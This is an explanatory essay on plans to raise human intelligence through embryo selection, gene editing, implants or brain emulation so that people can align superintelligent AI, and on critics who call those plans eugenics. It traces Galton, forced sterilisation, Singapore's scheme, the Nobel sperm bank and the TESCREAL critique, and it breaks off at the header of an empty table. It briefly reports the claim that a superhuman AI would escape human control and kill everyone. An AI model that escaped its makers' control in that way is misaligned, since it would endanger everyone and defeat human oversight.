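# Enhancing human intelligence to survive AI, and the charge that this is elitism and eugenics

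## The plans to enhance humans first, and who objects to them

The enhancement-first proposal is to raise the intelligence of some humans before anyone builds superintelligent AI, so that they can make that AI safe. A superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Most supporters of the plan expect such an AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present knowledge. Critics call the plan elitist, and they call it eugenics, after the movement that tried to improve the hereditary quality of populations by influencing who had children. The dispute is recent and involves few people, but fertility clinics already sell some of the techniques in question.

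### Why some researchers look to smarter humans

The technical problem behind the plan is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think present-day humans cannot solve it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The central prediction of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that humans who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

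Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancement on the book's website, chiefly in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They believe that alignment has a solution but that humans are nowhere near it, and that a researcher's confidence in having found it is poor evidence of having found it. They compare this to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely thinking one knows, yet alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Science usually survives such errors because scientists can learn from their failures, and one alchemist's mistake does not wipe out the species, but they think a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

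Many AI researchers would give the job to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. So they look for a smarter problem-solver whose motives people already understand. They write that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic social motives, emotions and kind of brain as everyone else.

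Suppose someone makes a few such people cleverer still, one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They might begin to catch themselves rationalising, or noticing only the evidence that suits them. They would still make mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident, and the ideas they expected to work would work. Einstein is the model because he reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. The plan also requires time, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large number of enhanced researchers spending years or decades on the problem.

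The argument depends mostly on greater intelligence leading to better self-correction, which is a conjecture. Einstein is an awkward example, since he spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares write "might" throughout this passage and call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, but they are more confident that it deserves much more investment than it gets. They also don't treat shared human motives as a guarantee. They accept that people can reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced group, and they think the danger is manageable if its members start out kind, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

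Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, came to the same low estimate of present humans after seven years at MIRI. Mother Jones (2026) reported that he concluded he was not smart enough to solve the problem and that probably nobody is. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a target of many people whose cognitive abilities lie seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15). A bell curve predicts one such person in about a trillion, several times the number of humans who have ever lived, so no talent search could find the people his plan needs.

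Benson-Tilsen's other arguments do not depend on anyone solving alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, he borrows the "reversal test" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks making people less intelligent would not lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so he concludes that a higher level is probably safer, though he says this is not really a proof. He also argues that a world with millions of geniuses already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI, and that AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves.

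An obvious objection is that some people with enhanced intelligence would build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection valid, but answers that a society that steers its smartest members into such work has a deep fault, and that fixing it will take more intelligence. That helps only if the fault is fixed before AI causes a disaster. He has since written a companion piece on how enhancement could raise the risk, and in *New cause area* (2026), posted as TsviBT, he says he still expects enhancement to help but is not sure.

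### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the first step is to shut down the companies at the frontier of AI. They think that even people far beyond Einstein's level probably could not align a superintelligence during an arms race. They invite people who dislike human enhancement to join them in demanding the shutdown and to argue about the rest afterwards.

They propose enhancing humans because they doubt that a ban can hold for good. In the questions and answers for Chapter 13 of the book, they say that no monitoring regime can last forever and that humanity will need some other "off-ramp". Of several candidates, they currently think smarter humans are the most promising. They write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help the planet through the transition to superintelligence. They say humanity should proceed carefully, and that the ethical problems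 have to be weighed against the death of everyone if no other solution looks as good. A few lines later, they describe modest enhancement as not particularly drastic. That is hard to reconcile with the team of supergeniuses, and readers' views of the plan will depend a good deal on which description they remember.

Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who write online as GeneSmith and kman, rely less on a ban. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), they proposed editing the brains of living adults, partly because this might work before superintelligence arrives. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having a treatment ready for human testing within five years, and ranked the project below direct work on alignment. By the time of *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), they had turned to embryos, and thought AI would more likely than not take over the world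 before the first of these children grew up. They call the children a "backup plan" and expect gene editing to matter strategically in perhaps 10 to 20% of futures, those in which a war, an AI disaster or slow progress delays superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen puts a pause first but adds in *New cause area* that "in the long run, you still need an out".

### The methods, and whom they change

The moral dispute depends heavily on whether a change is somatic, affecting only the person treated, or germline, passing to that person's descendants. Mother Jones gives the example of KJ Muldoon, a baby from Pennsylvania whose liver could not clear ammonia. In 2025 his doctors treated him by altering two of the six billion DNA letters in his genome. They targeted only his liver cells, so any children he has will not inherit the correction. The same edit in an early embryo could reach every tissue, including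 the cells that later make sperm or eggs.

| Method | What it involves | Whom it affects | Do descendants inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A clinic reads the genomes of several embryos and ranks them by polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose which embryo to implant. | A future child, who cannot consent | Yes, though nobody alters a gene |
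| Embryo editing | Scientists rewrite chosen variants in an embryo, or in the stem cells, eggs or sperm from which they will make one. | A future child, who cannot consent | Yes |
| Gene editing in adults | Doctors send editing molecules into the brain cells of a living person. | A consenting adult | No |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Surgeons implant electrodes that link a brain to a computer or, in some versions, to another brain. | A consenting adult | No |
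| Brain emulation | Researchers scan a brain and run a simulation of it on a computer, where they can speed it up or modify it. | A digital copy of someone who agreed to the scan | No genes change |

Embryo selection fits the distinction badly because it determines which of several possible children will exist without modifying anyone, yet that child's descendants inherit the result. People in the field often group selection and editing under the word "reprogenetics", which means any technique that affects which genes a future child receives.

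Clinics in the United States openly sell embryo selection, but Australia, the European Union, Britain and the United States all prohibit editing embryos to start a pregnancy, Mother Jones reported. The biophysicist He Jiankui edited embryos in China, announced the birth of twin girls from them in 2018 and went to prison for three years. Denecke and Korpan count over a dozen countries with no law against such editing. Their method would be to edit stem cells rather than embryos, check the edits for errors, repeat the cycle, and only then turn a cell into an embryo. Early in 2025 they estimated that the state of the art was about ten cumulative edits in such cells, while a large effect on intelligence would take hundreds.

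Benson-Tilsen does not think the five methods work equally well. He puts an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations on adult gene editing, since the adult brain has already developed and many of its cells would never receive the edits. He notes that electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record. A half-successful brain emulation might itself be a dangerous advance in AI. Germline engineering, by contrast, "is the way that will work". Benson-Tilsen says he is not a trained biologist, and he labels the figures in his table comparing the methods as made up. But if his ranking is roughly right, the most powerful method changes people who never agreed to it. Enthusiasts could avoid most of the ethical trouble by recruiting only adult volunteers, but they would have to use weaker methods.

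He lists this as a problem. He replies that scientists could also give the child a genetic disposition to exceptional health and sanity. That is a reason to think the child would be glad of the choice, but it is not consent, though no child consents to an ordinary conception either. The other drawback of the germline route is delay. Riccardo Zucco, a reader of *New cause area*, objected that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 might be enough. On either estimate, enhanced children would be little direct help with alignment unless something delays superintelligence for decades, so this version of the plan relies heavily on the call for a halt.

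### Proponents, critics and the charge

The proponents' texts do not show that they want to enhance themselves. Denecke and Korpan proposed to "make alignment researchers smarter", but did not count themselves among those researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares name no candidates and ask only that the recipients be "visibly altruistic and charitable" from the start. Benson-Tilsen mainly has in mind children not yet conceived, whose parents would make the choice, and he wants the technology to be cheap and open to anyone.

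The proponents form a small circle. Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which has no connection with the university, in late 2024 to build a case for editing human embryos. Denecke and Korpan co-founded a company, Bootstrap Bio, which has since closed for lack of money, according to Mother Jones. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in the biology. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they ask scientists, funders and policymakers to get in touch, and they include work by the other three in a reading list. Benson-Tilsen cites Yudkowsky's endorsement as one reason he believes enhancement would help. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

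Yudkowsky also says he hopes for "a glorious transhumanist future". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Transhumanists hope for things like indefinitely long life, new senses such as echolocation, or von Neumann's gift for mathematics (the examples are from Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*). A person can favour smarter alignment researchers without wanting any of that, but several of the sharpest criticisms are aimed at the wider transhumanist hope.

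The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, who works on the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, the first of which is transhumanism, and in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they connected the pursuit of human-level AI with eugenics. Torres criticised Yudkowsky and Soares in a Truthdig essay, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025). The essay is about the beings that Yudkowsky hopes will one day succeed present humans, and does not discuss the crack team. Torres agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban only until humans know how to build it safely. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American organisation critical of heritable gene editing, carries the essay on its website.

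Other critics study reproduction and genetics. Jennifer Denbow, who researches reproductive technologies at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that the idea of optimising IQ reinforces a false belief that some people are "more worthwhile" than others. Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene therapies at Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, said that the embryo editors deceive the public when they talk of curing disease, because their sole purpose is "baby improvement". Some members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, also object, although many people in the movement share the fear of AI. When Benson-Tilsen posted *New cause area* on its forum, a user named huw replied that the movement's leaders should loudly condemn eugenics in every form.

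Critics charge that ranking people by intelligence and then trying to produce more of those at the top continues eugenics with better tools. They also say the plan serves a narrow, wealthy elite, some of whose members are funding the AI that supposedly makes it necessary.

Proponents reply that states carried out eugenics by sterilising and killing people, whereas nobody would force a parent to screen an embryo or an adult to accept treatment. Benson-Tilsen goes further and calls his liberal, pluralist version of reprogenetics "deeply opposed to eugenics".

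But he is uneasy about some of his own side's vocabulary. In the discussion under *New cause area*, he said he generally avoids the word "enhancement" for genetic choices because it seems to him to presume a notion of what is better, and hence of what is good. He regards that presumption as a core part of the eugenic outlook.

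## Eugenics: what the movement did and what the word covers

Benson-Tilsen's worry about people who presume to know what is better applies well to Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. Galton, a British scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word in 1883 from the Greek for "good birth". He believed that a nation could improve its people by applying the science of heredity to marriage, and that he could measure how good each person was.

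### Galton's programme

Galton's *Essays in Eugenics* (1909) reprints a 1901 lecture that sets out the plan in some detail. Galton assumed that "civic worth", a mixture of character, energy, intellect and physical strength, follows a bell curve, as height does, and he divided the curve into lettered classes. The highest class in his main table, V, begins about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and holds 35 people in every 10,000. As evidence, he compared his classes with those in Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted people mainly by their income and how regular it was. Criminals and casual labourers matched the bottom of Galton's scale, and the comfortable classes matched the top. Galton found the fit fair, but the comparison supports his scale only if one already accepts that poor people have less civic worth.

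He next calculated which parents produce the most V-class sons, assuming that people marry within their own class. Thirty-five V-class couples would produce six such sons, while 2,500 couples from the class just above average would produce three. A V-class couple was therefore about 143 times as likely to have a V-class son, so he wanted the nation to concentrate its money on the best parents. By the same table, 28 of every 34 V-class sons have parents from lower classes, because there are so many more parents in those classes.

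Galton proposed diplomas for outstanding young men and women, who would get dowries, healthy homes and help in emergencies if they married each other early. He thought an actuary could work out how much of this was worth paying for. The statistician William Farr had valued an Essex labourer's baby at five pounds, and Galton reckoned that a baby from the rarest class would be worth thousands.

This side of the work became known as positive eugenics, which means encouraging people with desirable traits to have children. Negative eugenics means discouraging or preventing people with undesirable traits from having them. Galton considered positive eugenics far more important, and he complained that people wrongly accused him of wanting compulsory marriages. But he was willing to use force for negative eugenics. In the 1901 lecture he endorsed segregating habitual criminals so that they could not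 have children. In *Memories of My Life* he went further and wanted "stern compulsion" to stop people with serious "lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality, and pauperism" from reproducing freely.

That passage from Galton's memoirs contradicts the claim that he wanted eugenics to be voluntary and that his followers made it coercive. A character in Scott Alexander's dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* makes this claim, and Alexander repeats it in his own voice.

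Galton (1904) gave his best-known definition in another lecture, *Eugenics*, where he described a science of all the influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race and of those that develop them to the best advantage. He wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation, and hoped the idea would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". Some of his audience doubted the science. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley pointed out that Shakespeare had undistinguished parents and brothers. Another physician, Charles Mercier, said that nobody could predict a child's constitution from its parents'.

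### The movement in power

Eugenics soon attracted people who agreed about little else. Benson-Tilsen, in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, counts reactionaries, conservatives, progressives, socialists and technocrats among its supporters, and hundreds of universities taught it. The American writer Madison Grant promoted the supremacy of a "Nordic" race, while the Communist biologist J.B.S. Haldane held a version that, at least later in his career, had little to do with race. The biologist Julian Huxley, who later popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a supporter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) adds the inventor Alexander Graham Bell and the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger. According to Alexander, some Black American leaders, including W.E.B. Du Bois, worried that only white people would benefit.

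The Catholic Church opposed sterilisation, Britain's Labour Party feared that eugenicists would target the working class, and liberal individualists objected on grounds of personal freedom. Benson-Tilsen finds little other moral opposition, though he says he is not well informed about the history and relies on historians such as Diane Paul. Most disputes were about whether the policies would work. So it is hard to blame eugenics on one political outlook, or to assume that holding a different outlook protects against it.

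American eugenicists pursued both halves of the programme. At county fairs they ran "Fitter Family" contests, where judges assessed families much as they assessed livestock. They also persuaded states to sterilise people whom officials considered feeble-minded, insane, drunken or poor. In 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state's power to compel vaccination extended to sterilisation.

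The woman in the case, Carrie Buck, had made the honour roll at school. A relative of her foster parents had probably raped her, and the family wanted to protect its reputation. Officials sterilised her as mentally deficient, then sterilised her sister on the grounds that the two shared the same genes. Alexander puts the number of people sterilised in America at 60,000 to 150,000, and historians usually give a figure near the lower end. California had the highest rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the practice did not officially end until the late 1970s. California, Virginia and North Carolina have since passed laws to compensate survivors.

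Geneticists learned that many harmful variants are carried by healthy people, so sterilising those who showed a condition would hardly change the gene pool. Benson-Tilsen writes that some eugenicists still recommended sterilisation, now arguing that the children of people with such conditions would burden society. Today's proponents often point out, correctly, that their genetics is far more accurate than Galton's or Grant's. That is less reassuring than it sounds if eugenicists could keep recommending sterilisation after the scientific argument for it had failed.

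German officials had studied the American methods. Under a 1933 law, Nazi courts ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people, and from 1939 doctors killed patients in institutions whom the regime called "life unworthy of life". Alexander puts the number of deaths in the campaign against disabled and mentally ill people at about 300,000. He adds that the Nazis tried to eliminate schizophrenia by killing those who had it, but that the illness is as common in Germany today as anywhere else. The regime also encouraged selective breeding for "Aryan" traits and banned marriages between certain groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the murder of six million Jews as an escalation of the same programme, because the Nazis claimed to be protecting the health of the German population.

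After the war, eugenics societies around the world changed their names. The American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology. Forced sterilisation continued for decades, but decisions affecting heredity gradually moved into clinics, where parents could have a fetus, and later an embryo, tested. Partly because they feared being associated with eugenics, genetic counsellors adopted a rule of "non-directiveness", informing parents without telling them what to do. In the studies the encyclopedia cites, parents end roughly 80 to 90% of pregnancies after a diagnosis of certain disorders. No official orders them to, and they are seldom thinking about the nation's gene pool.

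### Singapore and the sperm bank

Two schemes from the 1980s are closer to the present dispute, because the people who ran them wanted able people to have more children and did not force anyone.

In August 1983 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained in a national address that women with degrees were having too few children while less educated women were having more. He thought intelligence was mostly inherited, so he expected the country's supply of talent to shrink. The next year the government gave graduate mothers with three or more children priority in choosing a primary school. It also increased their tax relief and set up an agency to introduce unmarried graduates to each other. It offered poor mothers with little schooling S$10,000 if they agreed to sterilisation after their first or second child. Many voters disliked these policies, including many graduate women. The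 ruling party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points in the election of December 1984, and the government withdrew the school priority in 1985.

Lee's incentives for graduates closely resemble Galton's dowries. Couples could ignore the incentives, but the government had announced whose children the country needed. The offer to poor mothers is harder to call voluntary. A character in Alexander's dialogue compares paying people to be sterilised with paying them for their organs, and says poverty makes some offers too hard to refuse.

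The Repository for Germinal Choice was a private sperm bank in Escondido, California. Its founder, Robert Graham, had made a fortune from shatterproof spectacle lenses. He believed that natural selection had stopped working on humans, and that welfare programmes let "retrograde humans" outbreed the intelligent. To counter this, he set out to provide intelligent women with sperm from Nobel laureates. He had borrowed the idea from the geneticist Hermann Muller, himself a laureate, who had proposed something similar in the 1930s.

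Sources disagree on when the sperm bank opened. The Stanford encyclopedia gives 1978, Smithsonian Magazine's *Nobel Prize Sperm Bank Was Racist* gives 1979, and the usual date is 1980. The journalist David Plotz, who traced some of the families, wrote in Slate that Graham was already collecting sperm in the late 1970s and that the *Los Angeles Times* revealed the bank in 1980, which may explain the disagreement. The bank closed in 1999. It claimed 229 births by 1997, but Plotz later gave 215 in an interview, WFAE's *Telling the Full Story of 'The Genius Factory'* (2005).

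None of those children had a Nobel laureate for a father. Plotz wrote in 2001 that Graham had decided the laureates were too old, and said in 2005 that the three original donors had pulled out when newspapers compared the project to Nazi Germany. Graham recruited younger scientists and some successful businessmen instead. WTKR's *What ever happened to the sperm bank just for super smart people* (2014) cites Plotz as saying that Graham acknowledged all the donors were white.

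Graham described his purpose in two different ways. In an old interview that CNN (2014) rebroadcast, he warned that a poorer gene pool would produce more "useless and detrimental individuals". But at a news conference in 1980, he denied wanting a "superrace" and said he was thinking of "a few more creative, intelligent people who otherwise might not be born". A supporter of the enhancement-first proposal could adopt the second description unchanged.

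Plotz was in touch with about 30 of the children and found that most were above-average students, though some were below average and some had serious health problems. He credited their mothers, because a woman who seeks out a genius sperm bank is determined to have an accomplished child and would probably raise one anyway. Thirty volunteers are too few to show whether the donors' genes made a difference. One boy, Tom, wanted to attend a school for professional wrestlers until his mother told him that his genes made him better than that. He hoped that his father was Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, but his father turned out to be a doctor living in squalor in Florida, whom he eventually met.

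Most mothers seem not to have shared Graham's aim of rescuing the human gene pool, and most families ignored the survey he sent them in the early 1990s. The mothers wanted a healthy, clever baby, and his sperm bank served both aims.

### Four definitions

People who argue about whether embryo selection is eugenics tend to have different parts of this history in mind. Some mean only what states did to people by force. Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) observe in *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* that popular writers increasingly use the word this way, which they think is a mistake. The usage is historically odd because it leaves out the diplomas and dowries that Galton cared about most, the Fitter Family contests and Graham's sperm bank.

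A wider definition counts any attempt to improve a population's heredity as eugenics. Galton's 1904 lecture fits this, and Benson-Tilsen starts from a similar definition, an ideology of controlling reproduction for the sake of the population's traits. A variant is based on effects rather than purpose. The historian Daniel Kevles, whom Veit and colleagues cite, holds that a subsidy for contraception or genetic counselling is eugenic if it improves the gene pool and "dysgenic" if it worsens it, even when nobody intended either. Nearly every family policy will have some such effect, so this variant would count nearly all of them as eugenic or dysgenic.

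The bioethicists Calum MacKellar and Christopher Bechtel use a still wider definition, which counts as eugenics any decision meant to improve the genetic heritage of a child, a community or humanity. That includes decisions ordinary parents make about a single child. Veit and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that everyone who approves of prenatal testing, or of letting a woman consider genetic information when she picks a sperm donor, is a eugenicist. A pregnant woman who avoids heavy drinking protects her child's brain, and they think a woman who picks the embryo with the lowest risk of cognitive disability is doing the same thing by genetic means. The analogy is imperfect, because the first woman helps a child she is already going to have, while the second decides which child she will have.

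Defenders of "liberal eugenics" use the word in this broad sense. They hold that parents, not the state, may choose their children's genetic traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish themselves from the old movement by saying that they want to benefit the child or the family, leave the decision to parents, expect parents to want different things, and have better science.

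The remaining definition is about ranking people by their hereditary quality. The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to it when he describes eugenics as a mixture of the study of heredity and doctrines about the value of human lives. Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar view by looking for the movement's moral core. He imagines a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children, and judges this wrong and recognisably eugenic even though it forces nobody to do anything and prevents no births. He reaches the same verdict about an imagined social movement that presses poor people not to have children without any government involvement. He therefore rejects coercion, the prevention of births and state action as the essence of eugenics.

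Instead, he finds the belief that some traits are simply Good and others Bad, that everyone has a stake in them, and that society should therefore ensure that children are born with the Good ones. He thinks people who believe this easily slide into sorting persons, families and races in the same way. His definition deserves some suspicion, because he constructed it partly to show that his own programme, which he calls "genomic emancipation", is the opposite of eugenics. But his two imaginary cases are persuasive. They identify what many critics object to, which is selection by perceived worth, meaning choosing who is born, enhanced or favoured by how valuable they are judged to be.

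Some definitions of eugenics also contain a verdict. NHGRI's *Eugenics*, a glossary entry from the US government's genome research institute, defines it as "a discredited belief" that selective breeding can improve the "fitness" of future generations. This fairly summarizes the historical movement but is little help in judging a new technique. If eugenics is by definition a discredited belief, a method of selection that worked would not be eugenics, and nobody could use the word to ask whether that method was wrong.

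### Eight cases

Whether a particular case counts as eugenics can depend on the definition used. One of the cases below involves Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. A child gets it by inheriting a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent, and the parents are healthy carriers. Dor Yeshorim, a Jewish organisation, tests people for such conditions so that two carriers do not marry each other.

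In the table, "third party" means anyone other than the parents or the adult concerned, and "population aim" means the aim of improving a population's heredity.

| Case | Heredity | Population aim | Ranking of people | Coercion | Choice by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sterilisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as fit or unfit | Yes | Yes, officials and courts |
| Singapore's scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the mother's education | No force, but a large payment to poor women | Partly: the government chose whom to reward, and couples decided |
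| Repository for Germinal Choice | Yes | Yes for Graham, seldom for the mothers | Yes, donors by achievement | No | Partly: Graham chose the donors, and mothers chose among them |
| Screening for Tay-Sachs | Yes | Seldom | Disputed | No, though a community may press people to take the test | No |
| Picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ | Yes | Seldom | Yes, possible children by one trait | None on the parents; the child cannot consent | No |
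| Editing the genes of a consenting adult researcher | No, the change is somatic | No | Yes, if a sponsor selects by ability | No | Yes, if a sponsor selects |
| Emulating a chosen researcher | No | No | Yes, by ability and perhaps character | None on the person scanned | Yes |
| A scholarship for gifted students | No | No | Yes, by ability | No | Yes, a committee |

If eugenics means state coercion, only forced sterilisation counts, unless Singapore's S$10,000 payment leaves a poor woman without a real choice. If it means having an aim for the population as a whole, Singapore's scheme also counts, and so does the sperm bank, at least as Graham saw it. MacKellar and Bechtel's definition covers the first five cases, because each is an attempt to influence which genes children will have. If eugenics means ranking by hereditary quality, the first three cases count, and choosing the high-IQ embryo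 probably does too.

Tay-Sachs is the hard case for the ranking definition because some disability scholars think that selecting against a condition passes judgement on the people who live with it. Veit and colleagues deny this. One of them has type 1 diabetes, and they write that he still sees value in preventing it, although if there were no new cases, fewer people would share his condition and there would be less research into treating it.

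They also call genetic counselling for diseases like Tay-Sachs perhaps the most straightforwardly eugenic policy. But by Kevles's test of effects, Dor Yeshorim's matching is slightly dysgenic. A carrier who marries a non-carrier still passes the faulty gene to about half of their children. None of those children dies of the disease, so deaths no longer remove copies of the gene, and it should become slightly more common over many generations.

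The last three cases don't involve heredity. Two of them, editing a consenting researcher and emulating one, are methods that supporters of the enhancement-first proposal have considered. A critic can call these two eugenics only if the word covers ranking people on grounds other than heredity, and then it covers the scholarship as well. Galton might have agreed, since his 1904 definition included developing inborn qualities as well as improving them, and in 1901 he listed scholarships among the existing activities that "might well be extended". But most people approve of scholarships, so a critic who uses the word that broadly still has to explain what is wrong with selecting a researcher for a brain implant.

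The word "eugenics" can also fail to cover a great wrong. According to Alexander, the authorities sterilised about eight million people during India's state of emergency, from 1975 to 1977, to slow population growth. Officials withheld salaries and licences from people without a sterilisation certificate, and police picked up poor men at bus stops and railway stations. He thinks it plausible that well under half of the operations were voluntary. Nobody was trying to improve heredity, so by most definitions this was not eugenics, although it probably had many times more victims than the American programme.

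### The quarrel over the word

Some philosophers have tried to reclaim "eugenics". In 2018 Jonathan Anomaly published "Defending eugenics" in the *Monash Bioethics Review*. He argued that prospective parents have moral reasons to consider their children's traits and how those children will affect other people, and he worried about the future of the gene pool. Petitions condemned the paper, and activists called for his dismissal. The philosopher Robert Wilson replied in "Eugenics Undefended", criticising almost every premise. Wilson also demanded that anyone who defends eugenics in print engage with its history and the scholarship on it.

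*Can 'eugenics' be defended?* was a response to this exchange. Anomaly wrote it with Walter Veit, Nicholas Agar, Peter Singer, Diana Fleischman and Francesca Minerva, so it is not a neutral verdict. They argue that both sides waste their effort on a label, and point out that many people still support voluntary euthanasia even though Hitler had a murderous "euthanasia" programme. Using a distinction from Agar's earlier work, they say that slavery is essentially wrong, because no case of it is acceptable, whereas eugenics is "morally problematic", because it includes good and bad practices. Choosing what kinds of people will exist always carries some risk of repeating the old errors, and Agar wants to keep the word "eugenics" because it makes people cautious.

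That last point is hard to reconcile with the claim that labels don't matter. If the word "eugenics" makes people cautious, replacing it with "enhancement" will make them less cautious. Declaring that nearly everyone is a eugenicist also has practical effects. It makes the accusation sound ordinary, and it allows someone to move from approving of Tay-Sachs screening to approving of something quite different without defending the steps between. Wilson's demand for historical knowledge therefore seems reasonable, although Veit and colleagues fear that critics would never accept any amount of it as enough.

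Others would rather drop the word. A supporter of embryo selection for intelligence and health complained in *Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* that a single term covers both the Holocaust and swiping right on an attractive person on Tinder. The post recommends "epilogenics", a term coined by the internet writer Aella, for non-coercive ways of changing human genetics. It would cover embryo selection, gene editing and choosing an attractive spouse, but not state sterilisation or laws against marriage between cousins.

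One reader replied that campaigns of this kind rarely began with force. Officials in India first offered sterilisation, then gifts such as a radio, and later used compulsion. The reader asked how parents would stay free to refuse embryo selection in practice as well as in law, once teachers and neighbours started asking why they had not used it. Without an answer, the reader said, the new name was "just a rebranding". The post's author answered that a moral obligation is different from a legal one, and that there should be limits on using the state to enforce morals. This addresses legal compulsion, but the reader was asking mostly about social pressure.

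"Epilogenics" also distinguishes cases only by whether anyone was coerced. Graham forced nobody to donate sperm or use it, and he hoped to change human genetics for the better. His sperm bank would therefore be a clear example of epilogenics, despite his talk of "useless and detrimental individuals."

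## The argument from common descent: TESCREAL and its critics

People who agree on a definition of eugenics can still disagree about whether the old movement is relevant to new proposals. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think it is highly relevant. They trace a line of descent from Galton's followers to today's AI companies through seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

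Torres was a longtermist until about 2019 and knew many of the people concerned. In January 2023 they opened a series on eugenics in the online magazine Truthdig with *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, and that June they explained the acronym in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres's joint paper with Gebru, *The TESCREAL bundle*, came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. At a public discussion, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that the two kept stopping to explain which movements each person belonged to and could hardly get to their point, so they used the acronym to save space.

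### The argument step by step

In the paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a person. They argue that the values behind much of this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. A short version of their argument appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the whole argument, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows it section by section.

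Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton until the movement's decline in the 1970s, tried to change populations over many generations by influencing who had children. Second-wave eugenicists appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other new technologies made it possible, at least in theory, to improve people within one generation. Torres says the main difference between the waves is the method.

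Transhumanism connects the two. According to Gebru and Torres, first-wave eugenicists developed it by asking why stop at the best possible humans when they might create something superior. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, modern transhumanists combined this ambition with the new technologies.

The argument includes the other six ideologies because they grew out of transhumanism or share members with it. The extropians were the first organised transhumanists, and they wanted intelligence and lifespan to expand without limit, preferably with little government. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history. Modern cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, try to reason better. Longtermists, many of whom are effective altruists, think that influencing the far future is one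 of the most important things anyone can do.

Gebru and Torres find four properties common to all seven ideologies. The ideologies share eugenic roots, and the same people belong to several of the communities. Their followers expect either utopia or apocalypse, and often think AGI will determine which. First-wave eugenicists' prejudices and obsession with IQ are widespread among them. The ideologies are also influential, because sympathetic billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

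Gebru and Torres conclude from this that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI, although they accept that not everyone in the race believes in these ideologies. They also object on practical grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a system against the job it is meant to do. They want researchers to build AI for well-defined purposes instead.

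### From AI to enhanced humans

Supporters of the enhancement-first proposal want to halt the race to build AGI that Gebru and Torres attack, so the paper's conclusion does not apply to them as it stands. Some steps in its argument do apply, and a few apply more directly to enhanced humans than to AI.

| Step in the argument | Its role in the case against AGI | Its bearing on human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
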